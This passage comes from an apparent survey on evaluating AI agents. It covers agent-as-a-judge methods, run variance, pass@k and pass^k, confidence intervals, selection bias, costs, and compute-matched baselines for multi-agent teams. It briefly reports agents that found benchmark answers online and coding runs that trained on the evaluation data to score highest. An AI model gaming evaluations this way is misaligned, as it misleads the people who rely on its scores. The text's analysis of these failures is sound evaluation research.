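| Agent judge without trajectory | 88.5%, shift 3.3 | 83.9%, shift 8.2 | 90.4%, shift 0.3 |
| LLM judge with trajectory | 68.9%, shift 6.6 | 71.9%, shift 6.0 | 70.8%, shift 0.3 |
| Agent judge with trajectory | 92.1%, shift 1.4 | 86.6%, shift 1.6 | 90.2%, shift 0.5 |

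With trajectories, the agent judge's alignment averages about 90% and the LLM judge's about 70%. The two differ most in judge shift on OpenHands without trajectories, where the agent judge was off by 0.27 points and the LLM judge by 31.42 (the paper's text misprints this as 31.24).

A judge can have a small shift and still get many verdicts wrong. When given trajectories, the LLM judge also had a shift of only 0.27 points on OpenHands, but it disagreed with the consensus on 29% of requirements. It wrongly passed about 54 requirements and wrongly failed about 53, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the total.

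Judge errors also changed the comparison between systems. According to the consensus, GPT-Pilot, which divides its work among more than 20 specialized agents, led OpenHands by 1.9 percentage points in the share of requirements met. The agent judge put that lead at 3.0 points with trajectories and 10.4 without them. The LLM judge with trajectories put OpenHands ahead by 4.4 points. Trajectories therefore matter for a fair comparison, but Zhuge and colleagues had to collect them with custom code and warn that they are rarely available in practice.

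The agent judge took 118 minutes and cost $30.58 in model fees. This saved 97.7% of the time and 97.6% of the estimated cost of a panel of three experts, including their long discussion. One expert working alone would have taken about 19 hours and cost about $290 at the same assumed wage, so the agent judge would still have saved roughly 90% of both. The LLM judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much as the agent judge, $29.63, because it had no modules to select the relevant files.

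### How far the DevAI result reaches

The test covers 55 tasks in one field and three systems that all ran on GPT-4o. Their projects contained at most a few hundred lines of code, and finding the right file is harder in a large repository. Agreement on MetaGPT is weak evidence, because a grader that failed everything would have agreed more often than the LLM judge with trajectories did. The agent judge's 87% to 90% agreement on the other two systems is much stronger evidence, because it is more than 30 points above what such a grader would score.

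The evidence that the judge can rival a human expert is mixed. On OpenHands, the judge agreed with the experts' consensus on one more requirement than the best individual expert did, even though the consensus should favour the experts who set it. On GPT-Pilot, two of the three experts agreed with the consensus more often than the judge did. The experts' majority vote was closer to the consensus than the judge was on all three systems.

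The judge looks better than it otherwise would because some of its developers were also the raters, and the developers chose its modules by measuring alignment on the same tasks used to test it. Testing it on new tasks with different raters would be fairer.

Even 90% alignment is too low for reliable verdicts on whole tasks. A DevAI task has 6.6 requirements on average. If errors were independent, a judge that is right on 90% of requirements would get every requirement right on only about half of the tasks. When it had access to trajectories, the agent judge counted three tasks as completed by GPT-Pilot and two by OpenHands, whereas the human consensus was one each.

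### What counts as an agent judge

Later systems vary so much that the term "agent-as-a-judge" needs a definition. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for judges that carry out explicit checks and use the results. At least one check must obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reassess a judgment using another check's findings.

They describe an ordinary LLM judge as a function ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is the material supplied with it and ŷ is the verdict. An agent judge instead has a state s, which starts with the work and gains information after each check:

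- it chooses a check aₜ on the basis of the current state sₜ;
- the check returns a result oₜ;
- the judge updates its state to sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ);
- after the last check, it derives the verdict ŷ = g(s_T).

A judge can qualify as an agent even if its sequence of checks is fixed in advance, as it largely was in the best version of the 2024 system. Two judges that read each other's reasons and reconsider also qualify, even if neither looked at anything outside the transcript. Five copies of a model that score the same transcript and vote do not, even if they are assigned different roles.

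Most judges that look beyond the supplied material use search or run code. You et al. examined a sample of 34 tool-using judges and found that these were the most common tools. Some systems choose a tool based on the type of task, while others start with the supplied material and search only when that material doesn't support a claim.

### Panels of judges

Panels of judges can work in sequence, in discussion or in parallel. In AgentsCourt, a system for predicting legal decisions, agents argue for the plaintiff and the defendant before a judge model decides. This sequence makes the verdict easy to trace, but an early mistake affects every later step. CollabEval has its judges discuss their initial assessments until they agree or their assessments stop changing. Discussion can expose a mistake, but it can also lead a correct minority to change its assessment. Multi-Agent Verification uses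 parallel judges that each check a different aspect of the answer without discussion, then adds up their approvals.

The measured benefits of agent judges are uneven. You et al. compared five of them with three ordinary judges, which are reasoning models trained to judge without tools or other agents. On JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the correct answer from a pair, Multi-Agent Verification scored 44.8%, while the best ordinary judge scored 67.7%. TIR-Judge, a single judge that can run code, scored 66.7% on JudgeBench, but on RM-Bench, another set of answer pairs, it scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best ordinary judge.

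The judges used different underlying models, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of a panel or a tool. The answer pairs include no files or applications to inspect, so they are a poor test of judges designed to gather evidence. The results still show that adding judges does not make up for using a model that is bad at judging.

### Probing a phone or computer

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the judging between a reasoning model and an evaluator agent that operates phones. Suppose the agent being judged had to take two photos. Its screenshots may not show whether the camera saved them, so the reasoning model has the evaluator agent find the newest photos in the gallery. The system then summarizes both agents' runs as short claims, and the reasoning model checks whether the claims agree.

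Having an agent judge probe for evidence of success is practical because looking something up is usually easier than doing it. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, the same phone agent completed 66.7% of probing tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7. It still failed a third of the probes, and a judge can mistake a failed probe for missing evidence of success.

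Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, designed their verifier, VAGEN, to avoid unnecessary probes. It first checks the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these are not enough to reach a verdict, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the computer itself only as a last step. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both verifier and acting agent, the verifier had a success rate of 83.1% on OSWorld-Verified, and the agent completed 55.9% of the tasks. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a verifier that passed every run would be right 55.9% of the time.

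In *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one model decides what to check and when to stop, and a separate agent carries out the checks. For a task that required notes on every slide of a presentation, GPT-5.4 chose a bad check. It requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. A much smaller model trained to direct the checks chose a good one. It looked for a single slide without notes, found one and marked the run as failed. The training rewarded correct verdicts, especially those reached without a check, and penalized wrong verdicts most heavily when the judge had not checked anything.

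*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what tools add, because it compares the same models with and without them. The benchmark has 516 labelled runs on 155 tasks that involve web research, files and databases, or office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions so that the judge can inspect the final state.

### What probing adds

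| Study | Judge without probing | Judge with probing | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 88.4% (best of four methods) | 93.7% | Accuracy |
| Shi, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 | F1 |
| Shi, Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 | F1 |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues, VAGEN with a 4-billion-parameter model | 65.2% (best of three methods) | 64.0% | Agreement with the benchmark's grader |
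| Wang, Lu and colleagues, trained judge of the same size | 65.2% (best of three methods) | 74.1% | Agreement with the benchmark's grader |

Probing usually helps, but how much depends on how the judge uses it. When Dai and colleagues let the phone agent probe with only a simple instruction, accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 89.5%. False passes fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of all runs, but false failures rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. Better probing tasks and comparing claims raised accuracy to 93.1%. The choice of reasoning model mattered just as much. With GPT-4o instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy was 85.0%, lower than the 89.6% that the best judge without probing achieved on runs by the same agent.

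In AJ-Bench, tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 by 13.4 points. About ten of those points came from the three kinds of office task, the benchmark's smallest subsets, where tools raised F1 by 18 to 31 points, compared with 2 to 7 elsewhere. Office tasks make up only 104 of the 516 runs, but the average weights all seven subsets equally. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini with them, so a stronger model can sometimes make up for a lack of tools.

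Tools also did little to reduce false passes by DeepSeek-V3.2 on AJ-Bench's file tasks. It wrongly failed 30% of successful runs without tools and 9% with them, but it wrongly passed 50% of failed runs without tools and 49% with them. Its F1 rose from 60.3 to 72.6. About 45% of these runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 62. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 was 69.8 without tools and 62.7 with them.

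The judge had usually found relevant evidence before it made an error. Misreading a tool's output or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence accounted for 78% to 100% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors, depending on the type of task. In one run, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder but left one copy of each pair behind. The judge found every pair and recognized that a strict reading required moving both copies, but it passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation defensible.

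Larger models do not necessarily solve this. In tests by Wang, Lu and colleagues, untrained probing judges, from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4, agreed with the benchmarks' graders on 68% to 70% of runs, averaged over three benchmarks. A trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached 74.1%, and a trained 1-billion-parameter judge reached 71.6%. Both were trained only on OSWorld, where the larger one gained 8.3 points over its untrained version. It gained only 1.3 points on WebArena-Verified, so much of what it learned may be specific to desktop tasks. The graders' mistakes limit how high any of these figures can go.

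### Objections and replies

Agent judges cost more, with ProRe at about 6.3 cents per run and the judges without probing at 1.0 to 1.7 cents. Dai and colleagues argue that a more accurate judge wastes fewer successful runs when developers collect training data, and that this offsets its higher price once a run costs more than about $0.78. That argument does not apply to an evaluation with a fixed number of runs, but even there 6.3 cents is small next to the roughly $0.92 they assume for the agent's own run. VAGEN's verifier is more demanding, taking an average of 17.4 steps to check runs that had taken the acting agent 28.5.

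Probing can also change the evidence. A judge that opens an unsaved document may save it by accident and then credit the agent with saving it. ProRe tells its reasoning model to discard any claim about a change that the probing agent caused. When Cui and colleagues collect several verdicts on one run, they restrict the verifier to read-only actions. A different system also named VeriCUA, described in *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration for Computer-Using Agents* (2026), can inspect a frozen snapshot of the machine.

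Replaying the run in a fresh copy protects the original but may not reproduce the same state. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore tested their judges only on runs whose outcome stayed the same in six replays. This makes the test cleaner but excludes unstable runs, which an evaluator may also have to grade. Where a programmatic grader exists, it should record its result before the judge interacts with the environment.

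A judge may also make the same errors as the agent it assesses, particularly if both use the same model. VAGEN removes the agent's plans from the summary that its verifier reads. *Task-State Governance* (2026) goes further and gives the verifier fresh screenshots and none of the acting agent's reasoning or prompts. This prevents the agent's reasoning from swaying the judgment, but two copies of one model can still misunderstand an instruction in the same way. Using a different model for the judge reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

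Evaluators also have to validate the judge. A record of its checks makes this easier, because a reviewer can see which files it opened and why it reached its verdict. In one AJ-Bench run, the judge correctly found that a required file did not exist and wrote that the agent had failed to create it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed this error, which may have been caused by a token limit or a fault in the program that extracted the verdict.

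An agent judge still requires human-labelled runs from every system being compared, as an LLM judge does. The labels should not come only from other models. In AJ-Bench, a majority vote of six language models produced the labels for one of the two sets of web-research tasks, so agreement with those labels may partly reflect mistakes that the models have in common. You et al. also warn that a judge with access to websites or a command line can encounter malicious instructions or cause damage, so it should have only the permissions it needs.

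### When a simpler judge is enough

An agent judge is usually unnecessary when a script can read the result, even if the result doesn't appear on screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) pairs each application with a Python program that can inspect the application's preferences, plugins, bookmarks and files. An agent writes and tests these programs in advance, and evaluators can then apply the same checks to every run.

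An LLM judge is often enough when the transcript or screenshots contain the decisive evidence, as the accuracy of the simple phone judge in MobileJudgeBench suggests. An agent judge is most useful when that evidence is elsewhere and the tasks are too varied to check with scripts. Evaluators can combine the two by running the LLM judge first and using the agent judge only when the first verdict is uncertain. When comparing a team with a single agent, they should check how often each system's runs reach the agent judge. The LLM judge might accept a team's longer and more confident reports more often, and the team's failures would then receive less scrutiny.

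## Repeated runs, statistical uncertainty and cost

Even with a perfect grader, an agent's score depends partly on luck. Each token is sampled from several likely ones, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, a Qwen model earned 0.80 of the available credit on its first run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model earned 0.10 on its first two runs of the same task and 0.70 on its third, so the ranking of the two models depends on which run is compared.

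Averaging over many tasks reduces variation between runs but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A lead of two or three points based on one run per system may therefore be due to chance.

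Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it should always choose the most likely token, does not eliminate variation between runs. Small rounding differences still arise in the hardware, for example when a provider processes requests in different batches. On one Django task at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Changing the temperature can also change how many tasks an agent solves. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

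### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs allow two further measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

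Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, so its estimated single-run success rate is 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs. With only two failures, every group of four includes a success, so pass@4 is 1. Fifteen of the groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

An agent with a pass@4 of 1 could still fail four times in a row, since eight runs are too few to rule that out. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give a pass^4 of 32% instead of 21%. That calculation is correct when the true success rate is known, but it overestimates pass^4 on average when the rate comes from a few runs.

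Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass@k and pass^k values. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. Real agents fall in between. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a single-run success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 below 1%, so differences between tasks account for much of the variation.

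pass@k is useful when someone can recognize the successful attempt, for instance by running reliable tests. For a customer-service agent that issues refunds, pass^k is more relevant because a later success doesn't undo an earlier mistake. Both depend on k, so a pass@5 for one system isn't comparable with a pass@1 for another.

### Reliability across model generations

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models are also more dependable. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 corrected τ-bench airline tasks. Their 12 metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and safety.

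Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled simulated tool failures well but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which answers were wrong.

The study's consistency score combines how similar an agent's outcomes, actions and use of resources are from run to run. The outcome part is the average across tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, so a weak agent can look very consistent. If an agent improves from no successes on a task to four in five, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, even though most users would prefer the improved agent. Outcome consistency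 is therefore best read alongside pass^k, which rises only when agents succeed repeatedly.

### How far a score can be off

Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary on a fixed set of tasks. A second uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because another sample of the same kind could have been easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. With one run per task, a success rate p on N independent tasks has the standard error

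SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

and the approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. With 20 tasks and 50% success, the standard error is 11.2 points and the interval is 50% ± 22 points, or 28% to 72%. With 500 tasks it is 50% ± 4.4 points.

This formula is inaccurate for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. For three successes in 48 tasks, it gives an interval from about −1% to 13%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that never goes below zero, gives 2% to 17%. For two successes it gives 1% to 14%, so a one-task lead, like those at the top of MAC-Bench, is weak evidence that one system is better. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such alternatives whenever a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

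More runs reduce only part of the error. If V is the variance in true success rates between tasks, W the average variance between runs of one task, and K the number of runs per task, then

SE = √((V + W/K) / N)

In Miller's example, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V, the variance between tasks, is 1/12 and W, the average variance between runs of the same task, is 1/6. With 20 tasks, running each task four times instead of once narrows the 95% confidence interval from ±22 to about ±15 percentage points, and even unlimited runs leave it at ±13. Treating 20 tasks with five runs each as 100 separate tasks would therefore make the score look more precise than it is. If more tasks are available, spreading the runs over them gives a more precise score than repeating a few tasks.

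Related tasks are not fully independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. Treating WebArena tasks as independent could also understate the standard error, because many of them share a template.

The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the difference to be detected. The table gives Bjarnason and colleagues' estimates for SWE-bench Verified, based on the lowest, median and highest between-run standard deviations they observed. They assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% significance level.

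| True difference | Runs per system, low variation (0.7 points) | Median (1.5 points) | High (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers apply only to a difference measured on the same 500 tasks. Nine runs per system can establish a two-point lead on those tasks, but they don't show that the lead would hold on other repositories.

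Comparing agents on a single task requires many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored each finished program by how often it rated a late flight as more likely to be delayed than a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six pairings' average scores. Comparisons based on three runs per pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the observed differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent.

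Making three attempts and keeping the program that scored best on separate evaluation data raised the median result by 0.0081. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on that evaluation data, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Anyone who keeps the best of several attempts therefore has to reject invalid ones first.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

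Two systems usually find many of the same tasks hard, so a comparison is more precise when it looks at the difference on each task. Suppose a team and a single agent attempt the same 100 tasks once each:

| | Single agent succeeds | Single agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Team succeeds | 60 | 10 |
| Team fails | 5 | 25 |

The team solves 70 of the 100 tasks and the single agent solves 65. If the scores are treated as coming from separate sets of tasks, the five-point lead has a 95% margin of error of ±13 points. A paired comparison scores each task +1 if only the team succeeds, −1 if only the single agent does, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is then √((0.15 − 0.05²) / 100), or 3.8 points, and the margin is ±7.5 points. The lead could still be due to chance, because the results differ on only 15 tasks, 10 solved by the team and 5 by the single agent.

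When each task has several runs, researchers can resample by task to estimate a confidence interval for the difference between two systems' success rates. If there are 50 tasks, a program draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, and includes every run of both systems on each task it draws. It calculates the difference in success rates, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Keeping each task's runs together accounts for the correlation between them. The interval is still rough when there are few tasks, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also found resampling unreliable on small benchmarks.

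Yang and Shi resampled this way in their comparison of a single agent with a centralized team. With GPT-5-nano on 50 airline tasks, the team led by 2.7 points, with an interval from −6.7 to 12.7. It did better on 13 tasks, worse on 11 and equally well on 26. Its ten-point lead with the other simulated customer, mentioned earlier, had an interval from 1.3 to 19.3, which excludes zero. But the 7.3-point difference between the two leads had an interval from −3.3 to 18.0, so the choice of customer may not have caused it.

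That ten-point lead was also one of many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. On real results from six small models, five of 15 differences were significant before correction and three after.

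### Why the best of several teams has an advantage

Suppose a single agent and four team designs all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts 20 tasks. If their errors are independent, the highest of the four team scores will average about 61%, while the single agent's score will average 50%. Ignoring ties, the single agent will finish first only one time in five. Testing all five systems on the same tasks reduces the expected gap somewhat, because hard tasks lower every score together, but the highest team score will still average more than the single agent's score.

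Yang and Shi point out that when Kim and colleagues checked their predictions on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, they took the best of four team designs in each combination and used 20 tasks. Selecting the best design could account for some of the teams' measured advantage, although a team that loses despite this selection is probably worse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the bias when errors are independent:

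expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.03 for four. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and half their variance comes from real differences, the winner's score is on average about six points too high.

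Selection can also determine which system wins a close comparison between other kinds of systems. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines a program that automatically builds prediction models and reports the best of its candidates' scores on the test data. The program's median lead over the better of two rivals was only 0.10 points across 382 datasets.

To avoid the bias, researchers can choose the team design using one set of tasks, then compare it with the single agent on another. They can also report results for all four designs, or test four variants of the single agent and select the best in the same way.

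### Partial credit and full completion

Partial credit is useful when systems rarely complete tasks, because completion rates near zero can't show that one system usually gets much further than another. But partial credit can also rank systems differently than completion rates do. Suppose each of ten tasks has five goals. System A completes five tasks and meets no goals on the others, while system B meets four goals on every task. B leads by 80% to 50% on partial credit, even though it completes no tasks.

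A team could easily resemble system B if each agent finishes its own part but no agent combines the parts correctly. The MAC-Bench results with DeepSeek-Flash show a small reversal of this kind. Meta-Team scored higher than the single agent on progress but completed one fewer task, although both differences could be due to chance.

Partial credit also depends on how the designers divide a task into goals. Chen and colleagues took correct solutions to 12 MAC-Bench tasks and removed a piece of work from each. The incomplete solutions kept 75% to 86% of the credit on the six business tasks, but only 0% to 20% on the six software tasks. A progress score of 80% can therefore mean very different things for business and software tasks.

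Full completion is usually the better main measure for work that is useless until finished, such as a booking or a bug fix. Partial credit makes more sense when someone can use or continue the unfinished work, such as a research report.

### Tokens, money and waiting time

An agent can often raise its score by making extra attempts or checks, so comparing agents on accuracy alone favours those that spend more. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and others argued that ignoring cost leads developers to build needlessly complex agents. They ran each agent five times on HumanEval's 164 programming problems and plotted average accuracy against the total cost of model calls, with error bars for both.

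On such a plot, the Pareto frontier consists of the systems that no other system matches or beats on both accuracy and cost. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks at 10 cents each and agent B solves 60% at 50 cents. Randomly sending half the tasks to each would solve 50% at an average of 30 cents. A third agent that solves 45% at 30 cents is worse than this mixture, even though neither A nor B alone is both cheaper and more accurate than it. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore draw the frontier as a convex hull, which includes such mixtures.

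Cost can mean tokens, money or waiting time, and the three can rank systems differently:

- Token counts don't change when a provider changes its prices, but they need a breakdown. Yang and Shi's single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote in a pilot. A total would mostly measure repeated reading of the conversation.
- Money is what a user pays, and it depends on discounts for text that the provider has recently processed and stored in a cache. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated a cost of $0.08 per run for the coding agent pi and $1.86 for Claude Code, with the same model and provider. Most of the gap came from caching.
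- Waiting time, or latency, depends on how much work the agents do at once, as well as on the provider's load and limits on the rate of requests.

A team's overhead relative to a single agent depends on what is measured. Across the 12 comparisons that Yang and Shi priced, the median team run generated 2.8 to 6.1 times as many tokens as the median single-agent run. The team's calls cost 2.3 to 4.0 times as much, and the whole conversation, including the simulated customer, cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much.

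### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Comparing costs across papers is hard because each paper uses its own scaffold, prices and accounting. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built common software to run agents and record every model call. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web use, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000.

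Higher spending often did little to improve accuracy. The most expensive model was on the frontier of accuracy and cost for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest per token, was on it for seven. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two points. These results reflect the models and prices of September 2025. Because prices change (OpenAI had already cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release), Kapoor and colleagues also plot accuracy against tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the cost frontier for only one.

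Higher reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is close to an even split, which would be expected if extra reasoning made no difference and chance decided each result. The result suggests that more computation doesn't always help, but it is only weak evidence of harm.

Kapoor and colleagues leave latency off the leaderboard because their software runs hundreds of agents at once, and the resulting delays would not reflect ordinary use. They used the saved transcripts to check how agents earned their scores. Some agents had found the benchmark's answers online, and a τ-bench scaffold had included test tasks among the examples in its prompt, so they removed that scaffold's results.

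Cost also limits how often anyone can repeat a benchmark. A single evaluation run cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, so ten runs would cost about $130 and more than $4,500, respectively. When money is short, it is sensible to start with a paired comparison on the full set of tasks and add repeated runs if the gap between systems is small.

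## Matching budgets when one agent is compared with many

A team of K agents working for T rounds makes about K × T model calls. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, so comparing their final answer with one answer from a single agent compares 15 calls with one. Repeated sampling raises accuracy without any communication, so the team could win because of the extra calls alone.

In the debate experiment by Du and colleagues described earlier, a majority vote without debate achieved half of debate's gain over a single answer. If the vote used one answer from each of three agents, it needed half as many model calls as a two-round debate, so extra computation may also explain part of the remaining gain.

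### The PACE method

In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposed Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE), a procedure for separating the effect of communication from that of extra computation. Researchers record six resources for each system:

- thinking tokens, which the model generates while reasoning before it answers;
- total tokens, both read and written, across all calls;
- money;
- elapsed time, either as the sum of all calls or as the time a user waits;
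- independent samples, with the total number of calls recorded separately;
- uses of outside tools and verifiers, such as a search engine or a set of unit tests.

No baseline can match all six resources. For example, fifteen independent samples can run at the same time, but three rounds of debate must run one after another. Before seeing any results, researchers therefore declare which resources they will match. They label each resource as controlled, approximately matched, measured but unequal, or unreported, and leave unreported values blank instead of entering zero.

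PACE sorts single-agent baselines into four categories. In all four, no model call is given the output of a separate attempt, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines the answers.

| Category | Baseline | What a team's win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A: single pass | One answer from one agent | The whole system scores higher, for whatever reason |
| B: sampled | A vote over several samples, with costs left unmatched | The gain is more than the effect of taking that many samples |
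| C: resource-matched | A single agent under the same limit on a declared resource | The team does better under that limit |
| D: cost frontier | Single-agent accuracy measured at many levels of spending | The team does better than those settings at its own cost |

The letters indicate what the researchers matched, not how hard the baseline is to beat. A vote over 50 samples falls into category B, but it could be a much stronger baseline than a category C agent with a tight token limit.

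The central rule of PACE is that a team's gain counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of the declared resources. To rule out a gain, a baseline that used no more is enough. Suppose a debate solves 60% of questions with 20,000 tokens per question, and ignore sampling error:

- If a vote solves 61% with 15,000 tokens, debate has no advantage at its budget, because a single agent did better for less.
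- If a vote solves 57% with 15,000 tokens, the result is inconclusive, because the vote might catch up with another 5,000.
- If a vote solves 57% with 21,000 tokens, debate has a genuine lead over that baseline.

Even this lead is over only one way of using 21,000 tokens. Another way, a single long chain of reasoning, might solve 62%. A bigger budget can also make a baseline weaker. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40% of the time, a majority vote over many samples is wrong more often than a single sample. To test claims that a team is better, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore compares the team with the highest accuracy that the baseline reached with any number of samples within the budget.

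A useful baseline for a debate between agents is a vote on their initial answers, before they read each other's. A program can take this vote without extra model calls. If the vote is at least as accurate as the debate's final result, the later rounds used tokens without improving accuracy. Even if the final result is more accurate, the debate's advantage is still unproven, because the vote used fewer tokens.

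Developers also use computation to find a good team design, and papers often leave this out. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, trying 20 designs on 100 questions each and then running a final test on 250 questions took 5.8 times as much computation as the final test alone.

### How many samples cost as much as a debate

To match total tokens, researchers need to know how many independent samples use as many tokens as one debate. Suppose a sample has a prompt of c tokens and an answer of ℓ tokens. Let r = ℓ / (c + ℓ), the share of the sample's tokens that the model writes.

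Each of the debate's KT calls includes the prompt and an answer, so together they cost as much as KT samples. From the second round on, each of the K agents also reads the latest messages from the other K − 1. This adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k = 15 + 40 × 0.2 = 23. For example, if the prompt is 800 tokens and each answer is 200, the 15 calls use 15,000 tokens, and the 40 messages the agents read from one another add 8,000. The total of 23,000 tokens is enough for 23 samples of 1,000 tokens each. A vote over five samples, one for each agent, would use less than a quarter of the debate's tokens.

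The formula applies only if agents read just the previous round's messages. If they reread every message from earlier rounds, including their own, the second term becomes ½K²T(T − 1)r and the same debate costs as much as 30 samples. Message lengths vary, so counting the tokens in the logs is more accurate than using the formula. In the PACE experiment, a debate of this size on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, cost about as much as 22 samples.

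### Why messages can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well on an equal budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of C. Since M comes only from C, the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, applies:

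I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose one agent reads four documents and sends a half-page summary to a second agent, which must answer a question about them. The summary can't contain anything about the answer that isn't in the documents, and it may omit a date that the second agent needs.

The same reasoning applies to errors. An agent with all four documents could write the same summary, ignore everything else and answer as the second agent would. The best strategy based on the documents is therefore at least as accurate as the best strategy based on the summary. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) describe a more general theorem by Ao and colleagues, which states that a team that receives no new outside evidence cannot beat an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

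In a debate, each agent usually has the whole question as well as the messages, so a poor summary doesn't deprive anyone of evidence. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents start with the same evidence, their conversation adds no information about the answer beyond that evidence.

### What the argument leaves out

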